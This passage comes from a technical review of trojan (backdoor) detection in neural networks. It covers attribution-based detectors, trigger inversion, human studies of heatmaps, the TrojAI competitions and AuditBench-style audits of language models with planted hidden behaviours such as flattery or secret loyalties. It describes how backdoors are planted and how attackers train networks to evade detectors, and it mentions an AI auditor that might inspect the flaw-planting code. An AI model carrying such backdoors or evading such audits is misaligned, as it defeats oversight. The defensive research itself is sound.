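The method then sets one neuron after another, starting from the top of the ranking, to twice the highest activation in the layer and measures the network's accuracy on the clean images each time. If a few neurons carry the trojan, exciting them should have the same effect as the trigger, and accuracy should collapse early.

Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 10 points and an excited neuron has the value 10. If one neuron has a weight of 2 toward the target class, exciting it adds up to 20 points and changes the prediction. If a clean network spreads the same total weight over 20 neurons, each adds only 1 point, and it takes 11 of them to change the prediction. (This assumes that the neurons start near zero and don't affect the correct class.)

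Since the defender doesn't know the target class, the method draws one accuracy curve for each class. A trained classifier extracts features from each curve, keeps the highest value of each feature over all classes, and predicts whether the network is trojaned. Taking the maximum lets the same classifier handle networks with 5 or 25 classes, whatever order the classes are in.

All of this requires the ghost neurons to be somewhat active on clean images. A neuron that responds only to the trigger has zᵢ = 0 on every clean image, so its gradient-times-activation score is zero however large its weight. The SRI team argues that ghost neurons respond to both the trigger and ordinary image features, and illustrates this with heatmaps of one such neuron that cover the trigger and other parts of the picture.

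Measurements by Pang and colleagues suggest that clean and triggered inputs activate only some of the same neurons in a trojaned network. They listed the most active neurons in the next-to-last layer for each kind of input. In networks without a trojan, 97% of the neurons on either list were on both. In networks trojaned by six different attacks, the share was between 35% and 46%. An attacker could also try to reduce the overlap, and one of the attacks already uses a trigger designed around neurons that clean inputs rarely activate.

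### Why robust triggers might concentrate in a few neurons

The SRI team supports its method with a theorem about triggers that still work after small changes. An attacker has good reason to want such a trigger, because a sticker looks different in each camera image. The team also assumes that the defender can read the network's weights and has a small set of correctly labeled clean images.

The argument treats two classes, labeled c = 1 and c = −1, and looks at the weights of the last layer. To make the network robust, training prepares for the worst change of up to δ in every neuron. The loss for one example then has the form

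g(δ·Σᵢ|wᵢ| − c·Σᵢ wᵢ·zᵢ)

where g never decreases as its argument grows. A training step changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to

c·zᵢ − δ·sign(wᵢ)

The first term increases a neuron's weight according to how clearly the neuron signals the right class, while the second pulls every weight toward zero by the same amount. With δ = 0.3 and positive weights, a trigger neuron with a signal of 1 gains weight at a rate of 0.7, and one with a signal of 0.1 loses weight at a rate of 0.2. After many steps, the weak neurons' weights have shrunk toward zero and the attribution is concentrated on the strong neurons.

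The theorem shows that weak neurons drop out, but not that few strong ones remain. If 200 neurons all signal the trigger with a strength of 1, all 200 keep their weight. Robust training also has the same effect on the weights for ordinary classes when it covers the clean images, as it does in the team's description. A clean network trained this way would therefore concentrate its attributions too. The theorem makes the method plausible but does not explain why a clean network should look different, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

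### Results on TrojAI networks

The SRI team tested the detector on 810 small networks for handwritten digits and on three sets from the TrojAI program with 1,000, 1,104 and 1,008 traffic-sign networks. Half of the networks in each set had a trojan. For each set, the team trained the detector on 80% of the networks, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 10%, then repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing:

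| Detector | Digits | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI, integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SRI, gradient times activation | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.54 | 0.55 | not run | not run |

Cassandra computes a noise pattern that changes a network's predictions on many images at once and classifies the network by that pattern. Universal Litmus Patterns learns a set of artificial images and classifies networks by their outputs on them. For the SRI rows, a transformer reads the accuracy curves, and it generally worked a little better than a convolutional network.

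The preprint claims a consistent improvement of 10% over the best earlier methods, but its own figures don't show a consistent one. Cassandra was slightly better on digits and about equal in Rounds 1 and 3, and nearly all of the SRI method's advantage comes from Round 2. The SRI team also had to write its own version of Cassandra, which used a faster attack than the original. The abstract of the 2023 conference version, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, reports a smaller gain of 5.8 percentage points over attack-based detectors, and a gain of 23.5 points over methods that reconstruct the trigger.

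Round 3 also offers a rough check on the theorem, because its networks were trained adversarially to make them robust. If robustness made trojans easier to find, the AUC should have risen, but it fell slightly with integrated gradients and by 0.10 with gradient times activation. The SRI team suspects that adversarial training makes the simpler attribution method less effective.

The averages hide very weak results for some kinds of trojan. The SRI team broke down Round 2, using integrated gradients and the convolutional reader:

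| Trojans in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon patches | 0.83 |
| Color filters | 0.65 |
| All classes as sources | 0.95 |
| Two source classes | 0.63 |
| One source class | 0.55 |
| Poisoning rate of 0.29 or more | 0.78 |
| Poisoning rate below 0.29 | 0.62 |

For a trojan with a single source class, the detector was barely better than chance. One likely reason is that the accuracy curve averages over all clean images. If the excited neurons change the prediction only for stop signs, and stop signs are one of 20 equally common classes, accuracy falls by at most 5 percentage points. Attackers can easily choose this kind of trojan, and they have reason to if they care about only one kind of sign.

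The result for low poisoning rates is also problematic. The rate of 0.29 appears to be a fraction, so even the "low" group could include networks with a quarter of their training data poisoned. Successful attacks need far less. The sunglasses example used one poisoned image in about 10,000.

Another reason the digit networks were probably an easy test is that the trojaned ones were less accurate on clean images. The SRI team kept only trojaned networks whose trojan worked on at least 90% of triggered images, and these averaged 97.4% accuracy on clean images, against 98.6% for the clean networks. Every accuracy curve starts at the network's normal accuracy, so the classifier may have learned partly from this difference instead of the ghost neurons.

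### Synthesized images and game-playing agents

In *TrojanInterpret* (2023), Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues added artificial images to the clean ones. They made these by optimizing images to maximize or minimize the class scores of one trojaned network. They then stamped random triggers on all the images, without knowing the real trigger, and computed input gradients for every network under test. They reduced each network's gradients to a histogram of the values, with separate histograms for the top few percent, and trained a classifier on these histograms.

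The networks came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organizers deliberately made the trojans hard to detect. The average accuracy was 96% and the AUC 0.84 for blended triggers, compared with 62% and 0.57 for patches. This reverses the SRI result, where patches were easier to detect than filters. Pilipenko and colleagues point out that a small patch affects few pixels and so hardly changes statistics taken over the whole image. A histogram also discards the location of the high values, which is the most useful information in a heatmap for detecting a patch.

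The accuracy and AUC reported for blended triggers seem inconsistent. The challenge contains about two clean networks for every one with a blended trigger. At that ratio, a detector with 96% accuracy must have an AUC of at least 0.88, so either the two figures come from different samples or one of them is wrong.

Attribution on clean inputs has had its best results outside image classification. Reese and colleagues describe a detector for reinforcement learning agents that move through a simple world containing lava. It computes how each element of an observation affects the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In their example, the clean agent has negative attributions that keep it from stepping into the lava, and the trojaned agent lacks them. A classifier trained on known clean and trojaned agents reached an AUC of 99% and, without retuning, 98% in a version with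 randomized environments.

This case is unusually favorable to the defender, who knows in advance which behavior is dangerous and can collect observations in which the agent is about to show it. For a traffic-sign network, the equivalent would be knowing that the trojan makes it classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

### What a verdict leaves out

SRI's classifier and the other trained detectors return a probability that the network has a trojan. NeuronInspect also identifies the target class. The SRI method could in principle identify it by picking the class whose accuracy curve falls fastest, but the team found that such simple rules didn't work across networks with different architectures and numbers of classes. Its classifier instead merges the classes before computing the probability.

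Even a user who knows the correct target class doesn't know what activates the trojan. A persistent bright area on NeuronInspect's heatmaps might indicate the trigger's position, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the two coincided. The heatmaps also can't show the trigger's colors, because they have only one value per pixel. Finding a ghost neuron provides even less information about the trigger. The SRI team's heatmaps of such a neuron show the trigger because the team had images that contained it.

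Knowing the target class makes the search for a trigger faster. Neural Cleanse took 557 seconds for 43 traffic sign classes, or about 13 seconds per class. Running NeuronInspect first and inverting only the flagged class would take about 67 seconds, if the flag is right. *Interpretation empowered neural cleanse for backdoor attacks* proposes combining attribution and trigger inversion more closely, using integrated gradients. SRI's *Trinity TrojAI* repository has separate pipelines for attribution and trigger search. The search has separate scripts for polygons and color filters, so it has to assume the trigger's form.

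Detecting a trojan and identifying its target class don't require attribution either. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses only the labels a network predicts for clean inputs. The paper reports that in trojaned networks, the regions dominated by clean samples shrink and the target label takes up more of the surrounding area. The detector can use this to identify the target class when the trigger works on all classes.

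### Dependence on reference models

The SRI detector was trained on roughly 650 to 880 labeled networks in each experiment and tested on networks from the same generator. Its AUC therefore measures how well it recognizes new examples of the kinds of trojans it was trained on. The team did not report training on one round and testing on another, which would have shown how much the AUC depends on the similarity between training and test networks. To use the method on a single downloaded network, a defender would have to train reference networks and guess how the attacker worked.

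In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues note that one object-detection round, with two architectures and a single dataset, favored detectors trained on reference models. A later round with more varied networks was harder. They also found that moving a technique between domains, such as from images to language, took the teams significant work.

Benchmarks in which half the networks have a trojan make detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. A detector with an AUC of about 0.88 might catch 80% of trojaned networks while flagging 20% of clean ones. If one downloaded network in a hundred has a trojan, that detector would raise about 25 false alarms for every trojan it found, and it wouldn't give the user a trigger to test for any of its alarms.

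NeuronInspect needs no reference models because it compares the classes of one network with each other. This works only if there are enough classes to establish what is normal. Neural Cleanse uses the same kind of outlier test, and the SRI team says it did worst on the five-class networks of Round 1 because they had too few classes.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor the SRI team tested their detector against a network trained to evade it. Pang and colleagues did this for ABS, a method that looks for individual neurons with an abnormally strong effect on one class. They added the ABS detection criterion to the training loss, which made the trojans much harder for ABS to detect. An attacker could try the same against the SRI method by penalizing sharp drops in the accuracy curves, producing trojans unlike those the detector was trained on.

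## Tests in which people look for an unknown trigger

Someone who learns that a network has a trojan still has to work out what the trigger is. Attribution maps are poorly suited to this, even when they are accurate.

### The argument from data dependence

Casper and colleagues argue that a tool which works from a dataset can only describe how the network responds to features in that dataset. For attribution maps and trojans, the argument runs as follows:

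1. An attribution map scores the parts of an input that the user supplies.
2. A trojan does not affect the output for an input without the trigger.
3. The user's data do not contain the trigger.
4. Therefore, no map of the user's data can display the trigger.

Even a perfect attribution method cannot highlight a trigger that is not in the picture. In an example from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to rely on a red patch in its training images, and it classified a photograph of a sheep without the patch as a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that photograph could not show the patch that accounted for the mistake.

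Adebayo and colleagues point out that even a user who has a triggered image must compute the map for the class that the trigger leads to, and must notice that the highlighted feature shouldn't decide the answer. For a triggered image, that class is the one the network predicts, but with a clean image the user has to go through the classes one by one, as NeuronInspect does.

The assumption that the user's data lack the trigger is doubtful when the trigger is a natural object. For their fork trojan, Casper and colleagues relabeled about one training image in 1,500, each containing a fork, as a cicada. The trojan worked on 31% of images with a fork. If forks are equally common among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, about 33 of those images contain a fork, and the network labels about ten of the 33 as cicadas. The validation set has only 50 real cicadas, so a user who looked through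 every image labeled "cicada" would have a fair chance of noticing the forks.

However, a user who already has images that cause the failure would hardly need a heatmap. The same paper argues that such a user may learn as much by studying how the network handles those images. A heatmap might still save time when the trigger is small or looks harmless.

A trojan can affect a network's internal workings on clean inputs even though it leaves the output unchanged, as the detectors for clean inputs show. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* provides some of the strongest evidence of this. For each of three artifacts (a square, a stripe and noise), the researchers trained 100 networks to rely on the artifact and 100 normal ones. They then trained a classifier on integrated gradients maps from 140 of the networks and tested it on maps from the other 60.

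Guessing would be right half the time. On one dataset of simple shapes, the classifier identified the kind of network from a single map of an image without the artifact in at least 98% of cases. On another dataset, it was right for 84% to 90% of such images from the class associated with the artifact, and for 59% to 69% of those from other classes.

These results refute the strong version of the argument, that maps of clean images carry no information about the hidden behavior, but they don't give the user a trigger. The classifier returned only a yes or no, and it had been trained on 70 networks with the artifact it was meant to detect, so whoever built those networks already knew the artifact. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each artifact, which leaves open whether one could detect an artifact absent from its training networks.

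### Comparing heatmaps with those of normal networks

A person with some normal networks for comparison might notice that a trojaned one produces odd maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of clean images from normal networks with maps from networks that relied on a small tag in the picture. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for three of the four attribution methods was between 0.32 and 0.42, mostly in the range they call weak.

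They nevertheless conclude that the maps would not alert a user. The scores don't show whether this is right, because the paper does not report how similar the maps of two normal networks are to each other. If that figure is also around 0.4, the differences are ordinary variation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* found another problem, which is that the measure gave nearly the same score to artificial heatmaps designed to be ideal (0.991) and to pure noise (0.996).

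Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built the missing comparison into their score. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, and collected 24 abnormal ones, six of which had trojans. The anomaly score of a map is

(average distance to the 12 normal maps) / (average distance among the normal maps)

where the distance is a standard measure that agrees well with human judgments of visual similarity. They averaged the score over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a network as detected if its average exceeded that of every normal network. In a second test, they mixed 40 ordinary photographs with 40 abnormal ones, which for the trojaned networks meant triggered ones, and measured how well the score separated the two groups. The results for the six trojaned networks were:

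| Method | Networks detected from ordinary photographs | Triggered against ordinary photographs (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 0.37 to 0.93 |

Caricatures are a form of feature synthesis. A caricature is an artificial image that activates a layer of the network in much the same pattern as the original photograph.

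If trojaned networks looked exactly like normal ones, at least one of the six would score higher than all 12 normal ones about a third of the time, so the single detection by integrated gradients is weak evidence. Three detections would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but the result for guided backpropagation depended on which network was used to compute the distance. When Denain and Steinhardt tried two other networks, it detected one of the six trojaned networks with the first and five with the second.

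Integrated gradients nearly failed on ordinary photographs but separated the groups almost perfectly when given triggered ones, which fits the argument from data dependence. The second column overstates what the maps contribute, though. Each map explains the class that the network predicts, and on a triggered photograph the trojaned network predicts a different class from the normal networks. The maps would probably differ for that reason alone, and comparing the predicted labels would reveal the same photographs without any map.

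Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so only a failure would be informative. Real networks differ in much more than their random seed, and half of the trojans came from training sets in which 30% to 50% of the images were poisoned. The best method also depended on what the researchers had planted. They trained four further networks on images with the class number printed in a corner. Integrated gradients detected all four, and caricatures detected one. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for couldn't tell which of the two methods to use.

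### Asking people whether to trust a network

The distance between two attribution maps doesn't show how a person would interpret them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, then rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

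One of the networks had learned to rely on the background of its training images. Its median rating was 2 with both input gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), while a normal network received 4 with each, so these two methods made people more doubtful. With integrated gradients, both networks received 3. Most participants said the map had not highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended the network that relied on backgrounds.

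This was a favorable test for heatmaps, since the artifact was a visible background and the comments suggest participants saw it highlighted. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticizes experiments that show people only examples containing the bug, because somebody must already have selected those examples. Most of the work in detecting a trojan is finding such examples.

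Participants rejected networks with other defects more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied more on the predictions than on the maps. They add that this may be specific to dog breeds, which many people can identify themselves. A trojaned network predicts the right breed on clean images, so people would lack the cue they used most.

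In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues varied what the participants knew. They counted a network as defective if adding an artifact moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the associated class, a criterion that amounts to an attack success rate. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible artifacts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has illustrated with example images. A control condition showed only the predictions. The median ratings on the same five-point scale were:

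| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Defective, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the defective network. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. One point is a small difference here, since participants who were warned and saw only predictions rated the defective network one point higher than the normal one. Only TCAV with a warning brought the median below 3, and TCAV can't test a concept unless someone has thought of it in advance.

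A person who notices a highlighted artifact may still wrongly suspect a normal network. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to dog photographs and compared each network's gradient map with a map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a normal network that did not. When the artifact was a blurred background, the similarity to the correct map was at most 0.35 for every method and dataset, even on images that contained the blur.

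In both studies, participants rated how much they would trust a network. A rating of 2 could reflect a correct suspicion, a wrong one or general unease, and it would not give a buyer a trigger to test.

### A thousand participants and twelve trojans

Casper and colleagues asked people to identify the trigger itself. They used the twelve trojans described earlier and nine feature synthesis tools:

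- TABOR is a form of trigger inversion that adds penalties on the size and shape of the pattern to the method of Neural Cleanse.
- Four versions of feature visualization construct an image that strongly activates a neuron. They use either the output neuron of the target class or ten inner neurons that support it, and build the image either from waves or with a small network called a CPPN.
- Adversarial patches come from optimizing the pixels of a patch until it moves random photographs into the target class.
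- Two versions of robust feature-level adversaries make the same kind of patch with an image generator, which tends to give it recognizable content.
- SNAFUE starts from such synthetic patches and looks through 265,457 natural image patches for those that affect the network's inner layers in a similar way.

Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. They recruited 1,000 participants, 100 for each of the nine tools and 100 who saw images from all of them. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight features the images most resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in color or meaning.

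No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. SNAFUE, the CPPN images of the target class, and the two versions of robust feature-level adversaries did best, while TABOR and the images built from waves did worst. Showing the output of all nine tools together gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools worked for the style triggers.

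The images of inner neurons help show whether people can use a trace of a trojan inside a network to describe its trigger. Casper and colleagues chose these neurons by doubling each one's activation on clean images and keeping the ten that most raised the target class's score, a method similar to SRI's search for ghost neurons. Images of these neurons helped participants less than images of the target class's output neuron. The researchers suggest that a network usually recognizes a trigger with many neurons together, and that some of the chosen neurons respond to unrelated features.

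The multiple-choice format makes the scores overstate how many participants recognized the trigger. With eight options, if a share k of participants recognize the trigger and the rest guess at random, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/8, so a score of 50% means that only 43% recognized it. People also don't guess evenly among the options. Casper and colleagues suspect that TABOR's images, which looked essentially like noise, sometimes resembled the correct style more than the alternatives by chance. A real auditor would have to name the trigger without a list of options.

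The tools also used information that an auditor would lack. They searched for features that lead to the correct target class, which an auditor would have to identify among 1,000 classes. When a trojan was restricted to one source class, the tools that insert patches used images from that class. For style triggers, the researchers let TABOR's pattern cover the whole image.

This study did not include attribution tools. Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis gets better results from less information, since attribution often failed to beat an edge detector even on images that contained the trigger. The comparison is indirect because attribution was scored by correlation with a mask and feature synthesis by the share of correct survey answers, and these measures have no common scale.

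It would be hard to compare heatmaps and feature synthesis directly in a fair way. Participants who saw ten photographs with a smiley face pasted on each would probably pick the smiley with or without a heatmap. If they saw clean photographs, the heatmaps could not show the trigger because it would not be in the images. The evidence that feature synthesis is better for finding unknown triggers therefore comes mostly from the argument about data. The survey adds evidence that the synthesis tools sometimes work. A 2024 contest invited new tools for the same benchmark.

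### Blind tests since 2025

People can take a blind test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, four teams searched a language model for a planted objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). To make such tests repeatable, *AuditBench* replaces the teams with an AI agent. It uses 56 language models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, into models in four ways. Some behaviors appear in many conversations and others only in certain contexts. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools.

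Given ten guesses, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has another model write many varied texts for the target model to continue. Tools that read or change the target model's internal activations generally did worse than the best tools that use only its outputs. None of the tools was an attribution map, so the results don't show how well one would do, but they do show that evidence can fail to help an investigator. Some tools found relevant evidence when tested alone, but the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from it.

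*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes the precautions such a test needs. A language model audits clinical prediction models, some with a planted flaw, using only a calculator that returns their predictions. The calculator hides the layer that adds the flaw, even in its error messages, and flawed models return predictions in the same format as clean ones. A program counts attempts to look inside the calculator, and the researchers read each one. Without these precautions, the auditor might find the code that plants the flaw instead of inferring the flaw from the predictions.

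### From planted trojans to natural faults

Researchers plant trojans partly as stand-ins for faults that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool, for reasons that include the small number of trojans and the multiple-choice questions. Failure to find a trojan can still seem like strong evidence against a tool, because poisoning usually links the trigger strongly to the output.

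The results also cast doubt on the assumption that a trojan is easy to find if its trigger activates it reliably. The style triggers activated their trojans about as reliably as the patch triggers did, yet no tool helped people find them. It probably mattered more whether a tool could produce an image that resembled the trigger, and a tool that produces a patch can't easily show that a texture should cover the whole picture.

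The inference has a further weakness when applied to attribution. A trojan is hard to find because its trigger is missing from the available data, whereas many natural faults come from features that are common in the data. If a network uses a hospital's tag to diagnose arthritis, for example, the tag appears in that hospital's radiographs, and an attribution map of one of those images could highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues advise using attribution in this way, to check a suspected visible artifact on images that contain it. Attribution's failure to reveal a missing trigger is little evidence against this use, and its false alarms on normal networks are a more relevant concern.

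A trojan test counts only the planted trigger as correct, whereas any real weakness is worth finding in an ordinary network. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the images SNAFUE searches, it ranked the real trigger among its ten best for only two of them. But on a network without planted trojans, the same tool found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope can make the network classify it as a carton, and that black and white birds can lead to the classification "killer whale". They ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses, and for 963 pairs the best natural patch moved at least half of the test images into the target class. SNAFUE can therefore help an engineer find some of a network's faults, even though it would often miss a trigger planted by an attacker.

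Success on planted behavior also doesn't guarantee success on natural behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behavior were easier to audit than models trained on conversations that demonstrated it. So a tool's score depends partly on how the experimenters planted the behavior, and a natural fault may not resemble behavior planted in either way.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools on behaviors that language models show without anyone planting them. The tools had helped investigators in earlier games with planted behaviors. In one example, a model misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An AI predictor judged whether such an edit would change the behavior, either from the conversation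 alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads the model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For the best documented of the three tools, a check found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. Similarly, a heatmap can highlight an object without showing what would happen if the object were gone.

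This experiment changed both the task and the origin of the behavior. Investigators in the earlier games had to discover something hidden, while the predictor was given the behavior and the proposed cause. The tools might still help discover natural faults, and Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains on planted behaviors carry over.

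## Attribution in trojan-detection competitions

In most trojan research, the people who test a method also planted the trojans, so they know the answers while they adjust its settings. A competition separates these roles. The organizers plant the trojans and keep some of the answers secret, and the entrants choose their own methods and submit results before they learn the rest. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 gave their entrants very different amounts of information:

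| Competition | What entrants received | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, 2020 to 2024 | Labeled networks for each round, from about 1,000 at first to as few as two later | Which test networks had a trojan |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | 500 or 1,000 labeled networks per task, plus ordinary training images | Depending on the task, whether a network had a trojan, its target class, or the trigger's position and shape |
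| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | A trojaned language model, its original version, 100 malicious outputs and the triggers for 20 of them | The triggers for the other 80 outputs |
| SaTML 2024 | One image classifier with 16 trojans, 12 of them already published | Four triggers |

### TrojAI's sealed tests

In each TrojAI round, teams developed detectors on a public set of networks and packaged them as self-contained programs. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the programs offline on a hidden test set of networks and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every twelve hours, so NIST held back another set of networks to check whether they had overfitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

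The organizers wanted automated tools, and Reese and colleagues explain that the sealed test also stopped people from solving the task by looking at the networks' inputs and outputs. Heatmaps could therefore be used only as input to a program that returned the probability of a trojan, so TrojAI could not test whether a person would recognize a trigger in a heatmap.

The first scoring rule was cross-entropy. If a detector gives a network the probability p of having a trojan, its penalty is

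−ln(p) if the network has a trojan, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

and the score is the average over all networks. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was 0.345. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence costs 4.6, as much as 13 networks at the target score. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the organizers later made the AUC the main measure, since it depends only on how the detector ranks the networks. The two can diverge widely. One entry in Round 2 had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for guessing.

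Reese and colleagues name two main strategies from the program. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's parameters without running it on any input. It was fast and worked best with many reference networks for comparison, but it became less effective as networks grew. Trigger inversion took more computing time and was "arguably the most successful approach", especially in the later rounds with larger networks. Techniques that worked in one domain, such as images, often failed in another.

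The report has no separate category for attribution, so this verdict does not rank attribution below trigger inversion. The report's chapter on trigger inversion includes SRI's work under the heading "Anomaly over Attention and Attribution Patterns". Some of the methods there search for triggers. TopoTrigger, for example, looks for patches that change the prediction and favors those that form a single connected shape. But SRI's detector for game-playing agents, under the same heading, doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

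### Two attribution detectors that scored well

SRI's detector for agents in a world with lava uses the agent's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of all its outputs with respect to all its inputs. If an observation consists of n numbers and the agent has k possible actions, the Jacobian J for one state has n·(k + 1) entries, n for the score of each action and n for the estimate of future reward. In effect, it is an input gradient map for every output at once, with the signs kept. The detector adds a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions, then combines many trigger-free states:

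probability of a trojan = ρ(Σₛ φ(Jₛ))

Here φ is a neural network that processes each state s separately, and ρ is another that turns the sum of φ's outputs into a verdict. The order of the states doesn't affect the sum, so the detector doesn't have to learn to ignore it.

The AUCs of 99% and 98% reported for this detector fit the leaderboard results, where SRI reached 1.00 in both lava rounds. However, the results table lists only the team, so a different SRI method may have produced the leaderboard scores. The table also has no SRI result for the two later rounds with game-playing agents, which used other environments. The detector also depends on a good choice of states, and Reese and colleagues suggest combining it with trigger inversion to find more states in which the agent is close to failing.

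The other success came from a Boston University group on the SRI team that included Kiourti, the lead author of MISA. The group computed attributions with integrated gradients or by multiplying inputs by gradients, then used them to train a classifier to tell clean from trojaned networks. In a round on networks that detect malware in PDF files, the method reached an AUC of up to 0.99.

The PDF task suited attribution unusually well. The networks took as input a list of 135 properties of each file, such as the number of pages or embedded scripts. Unlike a pixel in a photograph, a given position in the list means the same thing for every file and every network, so a classifier can learn what attributions to expect at each position. The organizers had also used SHAP, an attribution method, to design the triggers. They ranked the properties by their importance to a clean network and set between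 3 and 30 of the highest-ranked ones to very common or very rare values. A real attacker might do the same, but this concentrated the triggers in this round on properties that an attribution method already ranks highly.

The Boston group warns that its results depend heavily on the baseline for integrated gradients. It also expects the approach to fail for object detection and image segmentation, where triggers usually don't produce clear anomalies in the attributions.

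On images, the results suggest that attribution performed worse than trigger inversion. In SRI's own tests, its counterfactual attribution method had AUCs of about 0.76 in Round 2 and 0.72 in Round 3. In the competition, SRI scored 0.88 and 0.91 in those rounds, and Purdue University's trigger inversion scored 0.91 and 0.92. The comparison is rough because SRI tested on some of the public networks, while NIST used hidden ones. The table of competition scores also doesn't name SRI's method. Still, if SRI used trigger inversion, as the paragraph introducing the table indicates, it considerably outperformed the team's published attribution method.

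### Overfitting, and attribution applied to the detectors

NIST tested how well the detectors generalized by running the entries from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on networks from the other rounds. SRI's Round 4 entries did well on Round 4 but poorly on the two earlier rounds. Entries from a team at Purdue and Rutgers generalized better with each round, and some of the team's Round 4 entries also did well on Round 2. Within Round 4, detectors often scored better on the public networks than on the hidden ones, which suggests some overfitting. They did not score much better on the test set than on the networks NIST had held back, so teams had apparently not exploited the leaderboard.

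These results cover whole teams, so they can't show whether attribution transfers better or worse than other methods.

The organizers also used attribution to study the detectors. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict the detector's accuracy from properties of the network under test, such as its architecture, learning rate and trigger size. They then computed Shapley values to see which properties most influenced the tree's predictions. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked well across different architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to learning rates, the length of training, the network's accuracy, noise and the characteristics of the trigger.

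A score for "learning rate" is easier to interpret than a score for a pixel because the property already has a name. But the data are sparse, since the properties chosen for Round 4 allow about 900 million combinations and the organizers had around 300 networks. The scores also explain the decision tree that imitates the detector, rather than the detector itself.

### Explaining networks known to have a trojan

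Other members of the evaluation team tried to explain trojaned networks using activation patterns instead of pixel scores. For each operation in a network, they recorded which activations were positive and counted how many different patterns the images of one class produced. In a comparison of four traffic-sign networks, certain values of this measure appeared in the three trojaned networks and not in the clean one, but one clean network is too few to establish what is normal.

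They also compared ordinary pictures of a pedestrian stop sign with versions that had an Instagram filter as the trigger. In one layer, the two groups shared almost none of their frequent patterns. But a filter changes every pixel, so the activations of a clean network would change too. The comparison didn't include a clean network shown the same filtered pictures, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the trojan. The researchers write that such explanations are possible only if the training images, test images and networks are all available.

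Their experiments on language models ran into a similar problem. One used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into a large set of mostly inactive features. The active features differed between texts with and without the trigger word "playfully", but they differed in the same way for the harmless word "talkative", so the researchers could not conclude that they had found a feature for the trojan. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did recognize when a trojan was active, with an average AUC of 0.935, but only when their training data included examples with the trigger.

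### Searching with gradients and explaining with them

Many competition entries used gradients, but that alone does not make them attribution methods. An input gradient map shows the derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ of the target class's score for an existing image. A search uses the same derivatives to change the image:

x ← x + η·∂f/∂x

where η is a small step size. It repeats this step many times and returns the final image, or only the patch that it was allowed to change.

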